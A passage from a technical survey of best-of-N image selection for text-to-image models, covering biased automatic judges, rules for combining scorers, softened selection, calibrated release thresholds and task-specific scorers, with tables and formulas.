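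The disagreement is well supported. In a second check, which Bhatnagar planned before drawing its images, best-of-16 was behind by 6.5 points according to people and 10.3 according to the detector judge, but ahead by 3.5 according to the VLM judge. Raising the VLM judge's threshold for a pass barely reduced its mistakes on the selected images.

These results support using a judge that is unlike both the scorer and any reward used to train a model in the comparison. The size of these biases in other settings is less certain. Two researchers made nearly all the labels in the human checks, and most images have only one label, although the two agreed on 98 of the 100 images they both labeled in the first check. The prompts follow GenEval's templates, and the judges assessed correctness, not beauty. FLUX.1-dev gave similar results under the automatic judges, but nobody has checked its images by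 hand. The ranking of scorers can also change with the task, since a text-reading scorer worked much better on prompts that ask for written words.

### Judges that are right only on average

A judge can match people's average score and still be wrong about individual images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, using images generated without best-of-N selection. They used Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev to generate 6,240 images from prompts that specify a number of objects, such as chairs, or parts, such as dresser drawers. They labelled the images by hand, then ran 20 automatic judges on 2,280 of them. The judges were five VLMs, each run with and without worked examples, and with and without the option to reject an image as unsuitable for counting.

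Two of these judges came within three points of the human average, but one agreed well with people on individual images (a kappa of 0.76) and the other only weakly (0.28). A detector trained for the task gave an overall score only 4.6 points above the human one, although it agreed with people no better than chance. It scored phones 17.5 points too low, chairs 10.8 points too low and traffic lights 42.2 points too high, and these errors largely cancelled in the overall score.

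The 20 VLM judges also understated the gap between generators. People scored Qwen-Image-2512 25.4 points above FLUX.2-dev, while the judges put the gap at 0.4 to 17.9 points. Much of this discrepancy came from FLUX.2-dev's images of traffic lights. People rejected about 84% of them, often because several signal heads shared one pole, but the VLMs passed many of them.

When Li and colleagues added a third generator, Z-Image, people placed it 4.7 points ahead of FLUX.2-dev, but all four versions of the judge put FLUX.2-dev ahead by 3 to 6 points. This reversal depends on the traffic lights, where human annotators also disagreed most, and the annotators were the paper's own researchers. The reversal still shows a risk in comparing scorers, because a judge will favour a scorer that tends to choose the kind of image the judge wrongly passes.

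A more capable judge may help less than expected. GPT-5.5 counted the leaflets of a clover correctly in only 60% of the images that people considered countable, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 57%. Newer models may do better, but they should be checked the same way. The prompt also matters. Adding worked examples to one judge's prompt, with the example images separated from their labels, reduced its kappa from 0.69 to 0.33.

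### Benchmark drift

A judge that was once reliable can become unreliable as generators improve, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. An automatic benchmark needs prompts that are difficult for the generator but easy for the judge to check. Because the judge stays the same while generators improve, many of the recorded failures are eventually the judge's mistakes. For example, GenEval's judge scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image almost 18 points too low.

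In *EPIC*'s audit, GPT-5.5 disagreed with GenEval in every category. For example, it accepted 29 of 41 images that GenEval had failed on colours. GPT-5.5 is itself a VLM, so it may have been too lenient with some of them. The audit also covered only images that GenEval had failed, so it couldn't find wrong images that GenEval had passed.

Selection can cause a similar mismatch within a single experiment. Researchers may validate a judge on ordinary images and then use it on selected ones, where its error rates are different. Suppose someone corrected the VLM judge's result for best-of-16 by solving the earlier formula for h:

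h = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

With the value of f from the best-of-16 images, 34.7%, this gives about 70%, which matches the human figure. With the value from the RL-trained model's images, 18.8%, it gives 76.5%, which would wrongly suggest that best-of-16 does as well as that model. For the same reason, a rule for deciding whether to release a selected image has to be calibrated on selected images.

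### A short test protocol

The following procedure compares two or more scorers on one generator.

1. Before generating any test images, write down the prompts, the pool size, the scorers and the main comparison. Put position prompts in a group of their own.
2. Generate one set of images per prompt, for example 32, and have every scorer choose from the same pools. Include a random choice as the baseline, and record how often the top score is tied.
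3. Have people judge the chosen images in random order, without knowing which scorer chose them. If two scorers chose the same image, their results for that prompt are equal, so one label is enough. Give some of the images to two people and report how often they agree.
4. If there are too many images to label, add an automatic judge of a different kind from the scorers. Have people label a random sample of each scorer's choices, and use it to estimate s and f separately for each scorer.
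5. For some prompts, have people search the whole pool for a correct image. If they rarely find one, the generator is the limit, and a better scorer won't help much.
6. Report the difference between scorers for each group of prompts, with an interval. In Bhatnagar's second check, people preferred the choices of the 38-billion-parameter InternVL to those of the 8-billion one by 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.5 on 398 prompts. Narrowing that interval to two points either side would take roughly 1,050 prompts.

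## Combining scorers and limiting how hard they are optimised

If such a test shows that a scorer favours the wrong images, a developer can often reduce the damage without retraining the scorer. They can combine it with other scorers, penalise the faults it misses, select less aggressively, or withhold images that are probably wrong.

### Five rules for combining scores

Suppose a pool for the cups prompt contains five images, and three scorers rate them: an aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, and a VLM whose score is its probability of answering "yes". Because the scales differ, developers often normalise the scores before combining them, by subtracting each scorer's average over the pool and dividing by its standard deviation. The scores below are hypothetical.

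| Image | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | VLM "yes" | Raw average | Normalised average | Average rank | Lowest normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 2.71 | −0.25 | 3.67 | −1.54 |
| B | 5.9 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 0.52 | 3.00 | −0.81 |
| C | 6.2 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 2.45 | 0.03 | 2.33 | −0.72 |
| D | 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 2.45 | 0.12 | 2.67 | −0.59 |
| E | 6.1 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 2.44 | −0.42 | 3.33 | −0.83 |

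Five common rules select five different images:

- Averaging the raw scores selects A. The aesthetic scores span 1.3 points and CLIPScore only 0.14, so the aesthetic predictor has by far the most influence.
- Averaging the normalised scores selects B, because its "yes" probability is so far above the others.
- Averaging the ranks selects C, which comes second, first and fourth. Ranks ignore the size of the gaps, so the low "yes" probability costs C little.
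- The worst-case rule compares each image's lowest normalised score and selects D, which has no serious weakness.
- A minimum threshold selects E if the rule is to require a "yes" probability of at least 0.5 and then take the highest aesthetic score.

If the user insists on four cups, B is probably the safest choice, since VLMs count better than the other two scorers. The worst-case rule suits tasks where any serious fault makes an image useless, but it lets a poor scorer rule out a good image. A threshold puts one requirement ahead of the others, but the system needs a fallback when no image passes. Normalised scores and ranks depend on the rest of the pool, so removing a losing image can change the winner.

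### Ensembles in the inpainting experiments

Yuan and colleagues also averaged the ranks from all nine of their scorers, but used the result to choose training pairs rather than final images. GPT-4 graded the trained generators 82.2 for BrushNet and 84.6 for FLUX.1 Fill, both within 0.6 points of the grade reached by training with the better of PickScore and HPSv2. The main benefit of the ensemble was not having to know in advance which of the two would suit a generator. On a second benchmark, however, five of the nine scorers beat the ensemble with FLUX.1 Fill.

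Later refinements are harder to interpret. With training settings tuned for the ensemble, dropping VQAScore, which had done poorly by itself, raised GPT-4's grade from 83.1 to 83.7 on BrushNet and from 87.6 to 89.0 on FLUX.1 Fill. Keeping all nine scorers but weighting each by the GPT-4 grade it had earned alone raised the FLUX.1 Fill result from 87.6 to 89.2. The scorers' individual grades differ by only 1% or 2% on FLUX.1 Fill, so the weights were nearly equal and should have changed little apart from breaking ties. The 1.6-point gain therefore suggests that results vary by about that much between training runs, which makes the benefit of dropping VQAScore uncertain too.

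### Shared biases and irrelevant members

Averaging cancels errors only if the scorers make different ones. Suppose each of K scorers measures quality plus an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error in their average then has variance

(1 + (K − 1) · ρ) / K

If each scorer's error has variance 1, the error variance of the average of K scorers approaches ρ, the correlation between their errors, rather than zero as K grows. In the earlier best-of-16 model, one scorer raised quality by 1.25 standard deviations. Averaging nine scorers with independent errors would raise it by 1.68, but only by 1.42 if ρ = 0.5.

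Image scorers probably share errors, since several are fine-tuned versions of CLIP and some were trained on the same human choices. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their ensemble was still vulnerable to reward hacking. Generators trained on it did well under the public scorers, but GPT-4 gave higher grades to generators trained with a loss that also used the size of each image's lead. Training with that loss still amplified biases that the scorers shared, so the researchers tried to offset them by giving more weight to CLIPScore and a similar model, Perception Encoder, which were trained on images and captions instead of human preferences.

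Adding an irrelevant scorer weakens selection even if that scorer has no bias. Averaging a useful scorer with an unrelated one of equal spread reduces the gain in quality by 29%, because the correlation with quality falls by a factor of √2. The aesthetic predictor probably had this effect in Ma and colleagues' ensemble on T2I-CompBench.

### Penalties for faults that scorers miss

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that many scorers fail to prevent structural faults, such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets. They trained the generator Janus-Pro with HPS, with the object detector Grounding DINO, and with both together, and all three setups produced such faults. Combining the two scorers gave steadier gains than using either alone, but the images still looked oversaturated.

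They also tested scorers on 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, with visible faults in only one image. This test is close to best-of-N selection. Counting ties as half, ImageReward chose the clean image 68% of the time, HPS 53% and the aesthetic predictor 42%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

To fill this gap, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, which asks a VLM whether an image contains unintended artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. The score is

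p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS and Grounding DINO during training raised the realism grade that GPT-4o gave the images from 0.48 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic grade from 0.60 to 0.52. Best-of-N selection could include the ArtifactReward score in a normalised average or use it as a threshold.

A larger composite score comes from Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. It too was designed for training:

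R = z*_preference + z_presence + g · z_absence

Each z is a normalised score. The preference term comes from PickScore or from a new scorer trained on about five million votes on Arena, a website where users compare images. For the presence term, a VLM answers a checklist of questions about what the prompt requested. The absence term uses a similar checklist for unwanted additions. It counts only when the prompt calls for strict adherence (g = 1), because an extra figure in "a country road in an Impressionist style" may be a legitimate creative choice. Detectors check for known forms of reward hacking, such as garbled text that nobody requested. If a detector finds a fault, any positive preference score becomes zero, as the asterisk indicates.

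The researchers trained FLUX.2-dev with different parts of this sum and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the results with the original generator's images. With the Arena scorer alone, the trained model won 50.7% of comparisons. Adding the presence term raised this to 58.9%, and adding the absence term raised it to 64.2%, or 60.5% if the absence term applied to every prompt. The detectors left the overall win rate almost unchanged at 63.5%, but using their output as a fourth term in the sum lowered it to 52.6%. In blind votes on Arena, the final model, which averaged the weights of two training runs, scored 69 Elo points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons between them.

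The same sum could rank the candidates in a best-of-N pool, with averages and standard deviations calculated over the pool. Suppose an attractive image scores 1.5 for preference and 0.3 for presence but contains garbled text. The veto cuts its total from 1.8 to 0.3, so a plainer image with scores of 0.4 and 0.5 wins with a total of 0.9.

Some of the design wouldn't carry over to best-of-N selection. One detector checks whether training has made images more photographic than the original generator's, but in best-of-N every candidate comes from the original generator. Ban and colleagues chose a veto so that the generator couldn't learn to gain reward by satisfying the detectors. Best-of-N doesn't train the generator, so a simple penalty might work as well.

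### Weaker selection

A developer can also keep the scorer and rely on it less. The simplest way is to use a smaller pool. Huang and colleagues derive the pool size that balances the two terms of their error guarantee, apart from a constant factor:

N ≈ (C · log(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3)

ε is the scorer's error on ordinary outputs, and C measures how rare good outputs are. Under the formula, halving the error justifies a pool at least 1.6 times as large. The formula can't give an exact N, because the constant is unknown and C and ε are hard to measure, so a developer has to compare selected images at several pool sizes. Khalaf and colleagues propose the HedgeTune algorithm, which finds the best setting for best-of-N and similar methods. If the scorer is good, cutting the pool from 16 to 4 loses about 42% of the improvement but saves three quarters of the generation compute.

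Soft best-of-N keeps the full pool but picks at random, favouring high scores. Candidate i wins with probability

exp(β · r_i) / Σ exp(β · r_j)

where r_i is its score and the sum covers all N candidates. With β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the divergence from the generator's usual output is at most

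log(N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−β · R)))

for scores between 0 and R. However large the pool, this never exceeds β · R. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) likewise proves that the expected score approaches a fixed limit, with a relative error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* thus supports treating β, not N, as the main control on selection pressure in large pools.

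Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which they call pessimistic. It multiplies the generator's probability of each image by

w = max(0, (r − λ) / γ)

The developer chooses γ, and a larger value makes selection weaker. The program sets λ so that the average weight is 1. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas in soft best-of-N it rises exponentially, so an extreme score has less influence. The program works in three steps:

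1. Generate and score N images, and use them to calculate λ.
2. Generate and score up to N more, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Deliver the first accepted image, or one extra unselected image if none is accepted.

This can take about twice as many images as best-of-N. But with a well-chosen γ, the upper bound on the shortfall is about √C · ε and doesn't grow with the pool. For best-of-N at its ideal pool size, the bound is about (C · ε² · log(1/ε))^(1/3). If C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds are 0.045 and 0.21, ignoring constant factors.

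The four cup images from the first example show the drawbacks of each rule. Scorer A scored the image with five cups highest, while Scorer B scored the correct image highest. The table's results for the pessimistic rule assume that the generator produces only these four images.

| Rule | Correct image delivered with Scorer A | Correct image delivered with Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0% | 100% |
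| Best-of-2 | 33% | 50% |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 10 | 13% | 96% |
| Pessimistic rule, γ = 0.1 | 22% | 95% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

With Scorer B, the good scorer, the soft and pessimistic rules lose only four or five points, while the smaller pool loses 50. The two rules lose so little partly because Scorer B rated the correct image far above the rest. With a narrower lead, they would choose it less often. With Scorer A, both rules do better than best-of-4 but still slightly worse than a random choice, because they continue to favour the five cups.

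The experimental evidence for these rules comes from language models. Aminian and colleagues compared a strong and a weak scorer on prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers. With the weak scorer, best-of-N got worse in large pools, and the soft rule reduced the decline. Their theory favours ordinary best-of-N when the scorer is accurate. Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on school mathematics, where it avoided the decline seen with best-of-N.

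*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism by lowering the scores of outputs that look unusual. With images, this could protect against strange artefacts that a scorer overrates, but it might also penalise a good image for an unusual prompt.

### Calibrated release

A system can also return no image when every candidate is doubtful. The usual method sets a threshold using test images, so that those that pass have a low average error. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error can rise when the system searches for an image that passes.

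Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. For easy prompts, 50% of images pass, and those that pass have an average error of 0.05. For hard prompts, only 5% pass, usually by mistake, and those have an average error of 0.8. If the system generates one image per prompt, one in 11 passing images belongs to a hard prompt, and the average error of passing images is 0.12. If it instead generates up to 16 images per prompt, with the same generator and threshold, and releases the first that passes, 56% of hard prompts receive an image. Images for hard prompts then make up 36% of those released, and the average error rises to 0.32.

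SHIP therefore calibrates the threshold on the output of the whole procedure. In the main experiments, one VLM estimates the probability that an image meets each requirement in the prompt. The error estimate is one minus the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a single clear failure raises it sharply. A second VLM, which the search never uses, measures the loss of the released image in the same way. For each possible threshold, the researchers replay the search on calibration prompts and calculate

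U = average loss + √(log(T/δ) / (2n))

Here T is the number of thresholds tried and n is the number of prompts that received an image. SHIP picks the most permissive threshold for which U is at most a target α. The true average loss of released images is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

This guarantee assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, that the prompts are independent, and that the replay matches the deployed system exactly. The developer must also fix the list of thresholds in advance. The guarantee covers the average loss across prompts as measured by the second VLM, but not the loss as judged by people or the loss on any particular kind of prompt.

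Yin and colleagues tested SHIP with FLUX.1-dev on GenEval 2, using 400 prompts for calibration and 400 for testing. The system considered up to 16 images and released the first that passed, with α = 0.30 and δ = 0.10.

| How they set the threshold | Prompts left unanswered | Average loss of released images |
|---|---|---|
| On all candidate images | 42.7% | 0.310 |
| On one candidate per prompt | 52.7% | 0.196 |
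| SHIP, without allowing for multiple thresholds | 56.2% | 0.162 |
| SHIP with the full guarantee, average of 200 splits | 60.9% | 0.148 |

The paper's main result is a fall in loss from 0.310 to 0.162, but the full guarantee doesn't apply to the second figure. Setting the threshold with one candidate per prompt also produces most of the fall. The first method treated 16 related images per prompt as independent, which made its threshold too permissive. Its loss of 0.310 (95% interval 0.267 to 0.355) is also too close to the target to show a clear violation.

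With the full guarantee, the system returns an image for fewer prompts because U includes a safety margin. If 156 of the 400 calibration prompts receive an image, the margin is 0.16, so the measured loss has to be about half the target. More calibration prompts would reduce the margin and let the system return an image more often.

Ordinary best-of-16 was less affected. With the threshold set on all candidates, its released images had an average loss of 0.225, already below the target. Images for hard prompts still became more common among those released, but choosing the best candidate for each prompt largely offset this. Calibrating with SHIP lowered the loss to 0.166 and left 50.5% of prompts unanswered.

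People also checked the images that the first-pass search released and found at least one requirement unmet or unclear in 38% of images with the original threshold and 28% with SHIP. Results were still poor for prompts with nine or ten requirements. In one test, only 5% of these prompts received an image, and the average loss was 0.398, well above the overall target.

The method also needs a suitable scorer. In a test with four candidates per prompt, no threshold on HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward, CLIPScore or VQAScore met the target, so the system would have released nothing. A release threshold has to work across all prompts, whereas best-of-N only has to rank the candidates for each prompt correctly. These scorers can still save computation by narrowing the pool before the detailed check. Using VQAScore to choose two of the four candidates halved the number of detailed questions and reduced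 the share of prompts answered only from 40.3% to 38.8%.

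## Designing a scorer for a particular task

General preference scorers have to cope with any prompt that a user might type. A developer who knows what the images are for can be more specific, by writing down what makes an image acceptable and then finding a signal for each condition. Suppose a bakery wants posters from the prompt "a red bicycle outside a bakery, under a sign that reads OPEN LATE". A usable poster needs:

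- one bicycle, in red, which a VLM can check
- a sign with exactly those words, which text-recognition software can read
- no warped wheels or stray lettering, which calls for an artefact penalty
- an attractive look, which a preference scorer can rank

The first three conditions are pass-or-fail, so they work well as thresholds. The preference scorer then only has to choose among the posters that pass. The list also shows which conditions the scorer has no way to measure. For example, if the owner wants the bakery to look "like ours", software can't check that without photographs of the real shop.

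### Choosing a ready-made scorer by prompt type

An existing scorer may be enough for common requirements. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 scorers with human ratings of 2,400 images generated for T2I-CompBench++ prompts. It measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Five of the scorers, including VQAScore, use questions about the image. DA Score's questions are about whether each object has the right attribute, while those in TIFA and DSG cover objects, attributes and relations.

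| Prompt type | Highest correlation | Second highest | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score, 0.77 | TIFA, 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Shape | ImageReward, 0.52 | DA Score, 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Texture | ImageReward, 0.73 | DA Score, 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Flat spatial relations | VQAScore, 0.53 | HPS, 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Three-dimensional relations | DSG, 0.43 | HPS and BLIP-2, 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
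| Non-spatial relations | HPS, 0.54 | ImageReward, 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Number | TIFA, 0.53 | ImageReward, 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Complex mixtures | VQAScore, 0.64 | TIFA, 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

ImageReward is a sensible first choice for shape and texture, and a question-based scorer is a sensible first choice for colour or long prompts. Each prompt type has only about 300 images, so a difference of a few hundredths between scorers means little.

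The correlations also mix prompts and generators, so they partly reflect how well a scorer identifies hard prompts. The six generators are old models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, that often leave out an object, so a scorer that detects missing objects can do fairly well on spatial prompts without assessing positions. That may be why ImageReward has a correlation of 0.39 on those prompts, although Su and colleagues found it close to chance when both captions named the right objects. Its correlation would probably be lower with a newer generator that draws both objects but misplaces them.

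*CARINOX* (2025) uses the same comparison in a method whose reward depends on the prompt category. For best-of-N, a developer could sort prompts by type and use a different scorer for each.

### Splitting the prompt into questions

TIFA and DSG turn the prompt into questions about the image and have a model answer them. DSG first converts the prompt into a scene graph, which lists the objects and how they relate.

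*Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list but asks for a probability with each answer. For a counting prompt, it asks whether there are exactly n objects and whether there are n + 1 or more; the second answer should be no. An image's score is the probability for the requirement it is least likely to meet, because one failure makes the image wrong.

The table applies this approach to the prompt "four red cups left of a plate" and the four images from the first example. The probabilities are invented, and the "five or more" column gives the probability that the answer is no.

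| Image | Exactly four cups? | Not five or more? | Cups red? | A plate? | Cups left of it? | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cups | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Four cups, one on the plate | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Four cups, in flat light | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
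| Five cups | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Averaging the answers selects the image with a cup on the plate, because four confident answers outweigh one failure. Multiplying the answers or taking the lowest one selects the correct image. Rounding each answer to yes or no would also work here, since only the correct image passes all five questions. However, the first two images would tie if the correct image were missing from the pool.

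Under the lowest-answer rule, an image's score depends heavily on the hardest question. If the VLM gives every candidate about 0.3 on "Is the light soft?" and higher scores on everything else, the other questions have no effect, and small random differences in the answers to that one question decide which image is selected. A developer can find such a question by checking whether the same one gets the lowest answer for nearly every image.

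Fan and colleagues compared scorers on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Two models answered Keystone's questions: Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of questions in one call, and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the percentage of images that GenEval's judge marked correct.

| Scorer, best-of-8 | Counting | Position | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
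| No selection | 56 | 26 | 67.8 |
| CLIPScore | 72 | 28 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | 79 | 29 | 76.4 |
| ImageReward | 71 | 34 | 76.7 |
| VQAScore | 76 | 41 | 78.0 |
| Keystone with Qwen3-VL-8B | 86 | 55 | 81.9 |
| Keystone with Jev | 83 | 58 | 82.0 |

Selecting with GenEval's own judge would give 90%, so Keystone achieved nearly two thirds of the possible gain and VQAScore a little under half.

Keystone with Jev has an advantage on position prompts because it has Jev draw a box around each object and then applies GenEval's own position rule to the boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only the yes-or-no questions and still reached 55%, so using GenEval's rule explains little of the lead in this test.

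Much of the improvement comes from the VLM that answers the questions. When Fan and colleagues asked Jev a single question about the whole prompt, it already beat the reward models they compared it with, and asking separate questions mainly helped with positions. A developer with a weak VLM should therefore try a stronger one before writing more questions.

The list itself can contain mistakes. Fan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract the requirements from GenEval's 553 prompts, and it reproduced the official list exactly for 546. Some of its errors were harmless, such as requiring an orange to be orange. But for one prompt it reversed a spatial relation, which would make the scorer score the wrong layout higher in every pool for that prompt.

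### Reading text and counting objects directly

Optical character recognition (OCR) software can check the text in an image more directly than a VLM giving a general verdict. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* used PaddleOCR to select images for 200 prompts that asked for between 3 and 53 characters of text. PaddleOCR had access to the requested text, but the VLM that judged the selected images read them without seeing that text.

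One way to turn a reading into a score is

score = max(0, 1 − edits / length)

where "edits" is the number of single characters to insert, delete or replace, and "length" is the number of characters requested. If the poster reads "OPEN LATF", it needs one edit out of nine characters and scores 0.89.

This score doesn't depend on where the words appear, so a poster with a blank shop sign and "OPEN LATE" printed across the sky would get full marks. Asking a VLM whether the words are on the sign would catch this error. If the program looks only for the best matching line, gibberish elsewhere in the picture doesn't lower the score, but a limit on extra text would catch it. The software may also misread decorative lettering that people find easy to read.

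A detector can count objects, but it may count a cup's reflection as another cup, or two overlapping cups as one. Selection then tends to favour tidy rows of well-separated cups, because the detector counts those correctly.

Developers can test for such weaknesses before generating any images. For the same study, Salil Bhatnagar ran both automatic judges on real photographs of 70 everyday objects and kept an object only if each judge found it in at least 80% of its photographs. Six objects failed, and another 12 had too few photographs to test. The judges counted accurately up to five objects but not six or seven, so Bhatnagar left numbers above five out of the prompts, and a task that involves larger numbers would need a different counter.

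### Learning rules from human choices

Some requirements are easier to recognise than to write down, such as a magazine's house style. AutoRubric-T2I, the rule-based scorer by Kao and colleagues, learns a written list of rules from people's choices between images:

1. Select 256 pairs with varied prompts and a clear difference in quality.
2. Have a VLM explain why people preferred one image in each pair, and turn its explanations into general rules.
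3. Score both images in every pair against every rule, using the VLM's probability of answering "yes".
4. Fit a weight for each rule, and keep the rules with the largest positive weights.
5. Find pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, have the VLM propose rules that would explain them, and repeat from step 3.

The fit in step 4 minimises

λ · Σ |w_j| − Σ log σ(z_i · Σ w_j · Δs_ij)

Here w_j is the weight of rule j, and Δs_ij is the difference between the scores of the two images in pair i under that rule. The label z_i is 1 if people preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second. The first part of the formula penalises every weight, which drives the weights of redundant rules to zero. The second part rewards weights that predict people's choices.

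Kao and colleagues tested the rules on MMRB2, a benchmark of image pairs unlike those in the training data. Using rules learned from HPSv3's data, Qwen3-VL-8B predicted 62.5% of human choices, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3 itself. When the model graded images without the rules, it scored only 26.5%, but about 63% of the pairs were ties, which were counted as errors. Counting each tie as half correct gives 58.0%, so the rules added about 4.5 points.

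On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 predicted 74.0% of choices, while the rules predicted 63.9%. A scorer trained on many choices is therefore still better when future images resemble its training images. The rules are more attractive for a new task with only a few hundred labelled pairs, although Kao and colleagues learned theirs from general preferences, not a single client's taste.

The other results come from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on different rewards and testing it on TIIF, a benchmark for following instructions. On short prompts, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.8% with HPSv3 and to 71.6% with the rules. In a separate comparison of four models on 20 prompts, 30 people chose the rule-trained model's image 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

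Unlike the weights of a neural network, the rules are in plain language, so a developer can read them. If the client sells blackout curtains, the developer can delete a rule such as "The scene has bright, warm lighting."

### Fine-tuning a selector

With more data, a developer can fine-tune a VLM to judge whether an image matches its prompt. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites the generator SANA 1.5, whose GenEval score rose from 0.81 to 0.96 when a VLM selected the best of 2,048 images per prompt. Going from one image to 2,048 takes 11 doublings, so each doubling added about 0.014 on average. Fan and colleagues note that the selectors behind such scores were trained on GenEval-style data.

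Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) trained selectors of this kind in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*. They generated 20 images for each prompt in an existing training set, about 118,000 in all. A language model converted the prompts into GenEval's format, and GenEval's automatic judge labelled each image as correct or incorrect. They then trained small VLMs to match those labels by answering "yes" or "no".

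The scorer ranks candidates by the probability of the VLM's answer, negated if the answer is "no". The probability breaks ties, since several candidates usually get a "yes". With a standard VLM and four candidates, choosing at random among the images that got a "yes" gave 75.3% on GenEval, while ranking by probability gave 78.8%.

The main risk is that the selector can learn the judge's mistakes from its labels. If GenEval's detector counts stacked cups as one and so rejects correct images of four cups, the selector learns to reject stacked cups. This does little harm for the prompt "four cups", since the pool probably also contains images of four separate cups. But for "a stack of four cups", the selector would tend to reject the images the user wants. A GenEval score can't reveal this error, because the same judge produced the labels and scores the test.

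SANA 1.5's score of 0.96 probably includes a large real improvement, since a pool of 2,048 images will usually contain some clearly correct ones. But the score can't show how much of the gain comes from better images and how much from choosing images that suit the judge. Measuring that requires human raters or an independent judge. Training the scorer on labels from another source also reduces the risk that it learns the judge's preferences. CrossPairs, for example, uses existing images with correct and altered captions.

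### Personalised images

Some generators learn to draw a particular dog or backpack from a few photographs. An acceptable image then has to show the right subject as well as match the prompt, and users often want a varied set. Xu (2026), in *Distribution-Calibrated Candidate Selection for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, proposes a scorer called DCAL for this task:

score = 1.00 · identity + 0.35 · prompt match + 0.15 · novelty

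DCAL scores each candidate image on identity, prompt match and novelty. Identity is the candidate's similarity to the closest reference photograph, averaged over two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. Prompt match is the CLIP similarity between the candidate and the prompt. Novelty is how much the candidate differs from the most similar image already selected for other prompts about the same subject. DCAL normalises the three scores before adding them because raw novelty varies much less than the other two.

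The test covered 30 subjects, with five prompts each and four candidates per prompt. Every rule chose from the same pools.

| Rule | Identity (DINOv2) | Prompt match (CLIP) | Variety (CLIP) | Variety (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.671 | 0.320 | 0.268 | 0.431 |
| Identity only | 0.756 | 0.318 | 0.237 | 0.317 |
| Identity and prompt match | 0.745 | 0.325 | 0.237 | 0.328 |
| DCAL | 0.745 | 0.326 | 0.244 | 0.329 |

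Selecting for identity alone made the images less varied and slightly worse at following the prompt. An image that copies the pose and background of a reference photograph scores high on similarity to it, so this rule tends to pick nearly the same picture each time. Adding prompt match to the score fixed the prompt-following problem but slightly reduced identity similarity.

The novelty term had a much smaller effect. Compared with selecting for identity alone, DCAL recovered about a quarter of the lost variety as measured by CLIP and a tenth as measured by DINOv2. A larger weight might recover more, but Xu limited it to keep the other scores within 1% of their values without the novelty term. The same networks selected the images and measured the results, and no people judged the images, so the gains may look smaller or larger to a user.

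### Edited images

In image editing, the user supplies a picture and an instruction such as "replace the goat with a horse". A good result makes the change and leaves everything else alone. A scorer given only the edited picture can't check whether the rest was preserved, so EditReward and EditScore also take the original picture and the instruction.

*SearchChord* (Deng and Lu, 2026) used both to select from 100 candidate edits for each of 700 pictures. The candidates varied in seed and prompt wording. The table shows how well the edited region matched the request, measured by CLIP, and how closely the rest of the picture matched the original, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. Higher is better for both.

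| Selection | Match in the edited region | Preservation elsewhere (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| One edit, no selection | 22.58 | 22.44 |
| EditScore, best-of-100 | 22.60 | 21.98 |
| EditReward, best-of-100 | 23.08 | 21.48 |
| EditReward, best-of-10 | 23.14 | 22.13 |
| Selection by the test's own measures | 25.22 | 23.39 |

Selecting with EditReward improved the edit but damaged the rest of the picture, while selecting with EditScore caused less damage but barely improved the edit. The last row shows that the pools contained candidates that were better on both measures. That row overstates what a practical scorer could achieve, because its candidates were chosen using the same scores the table reports.

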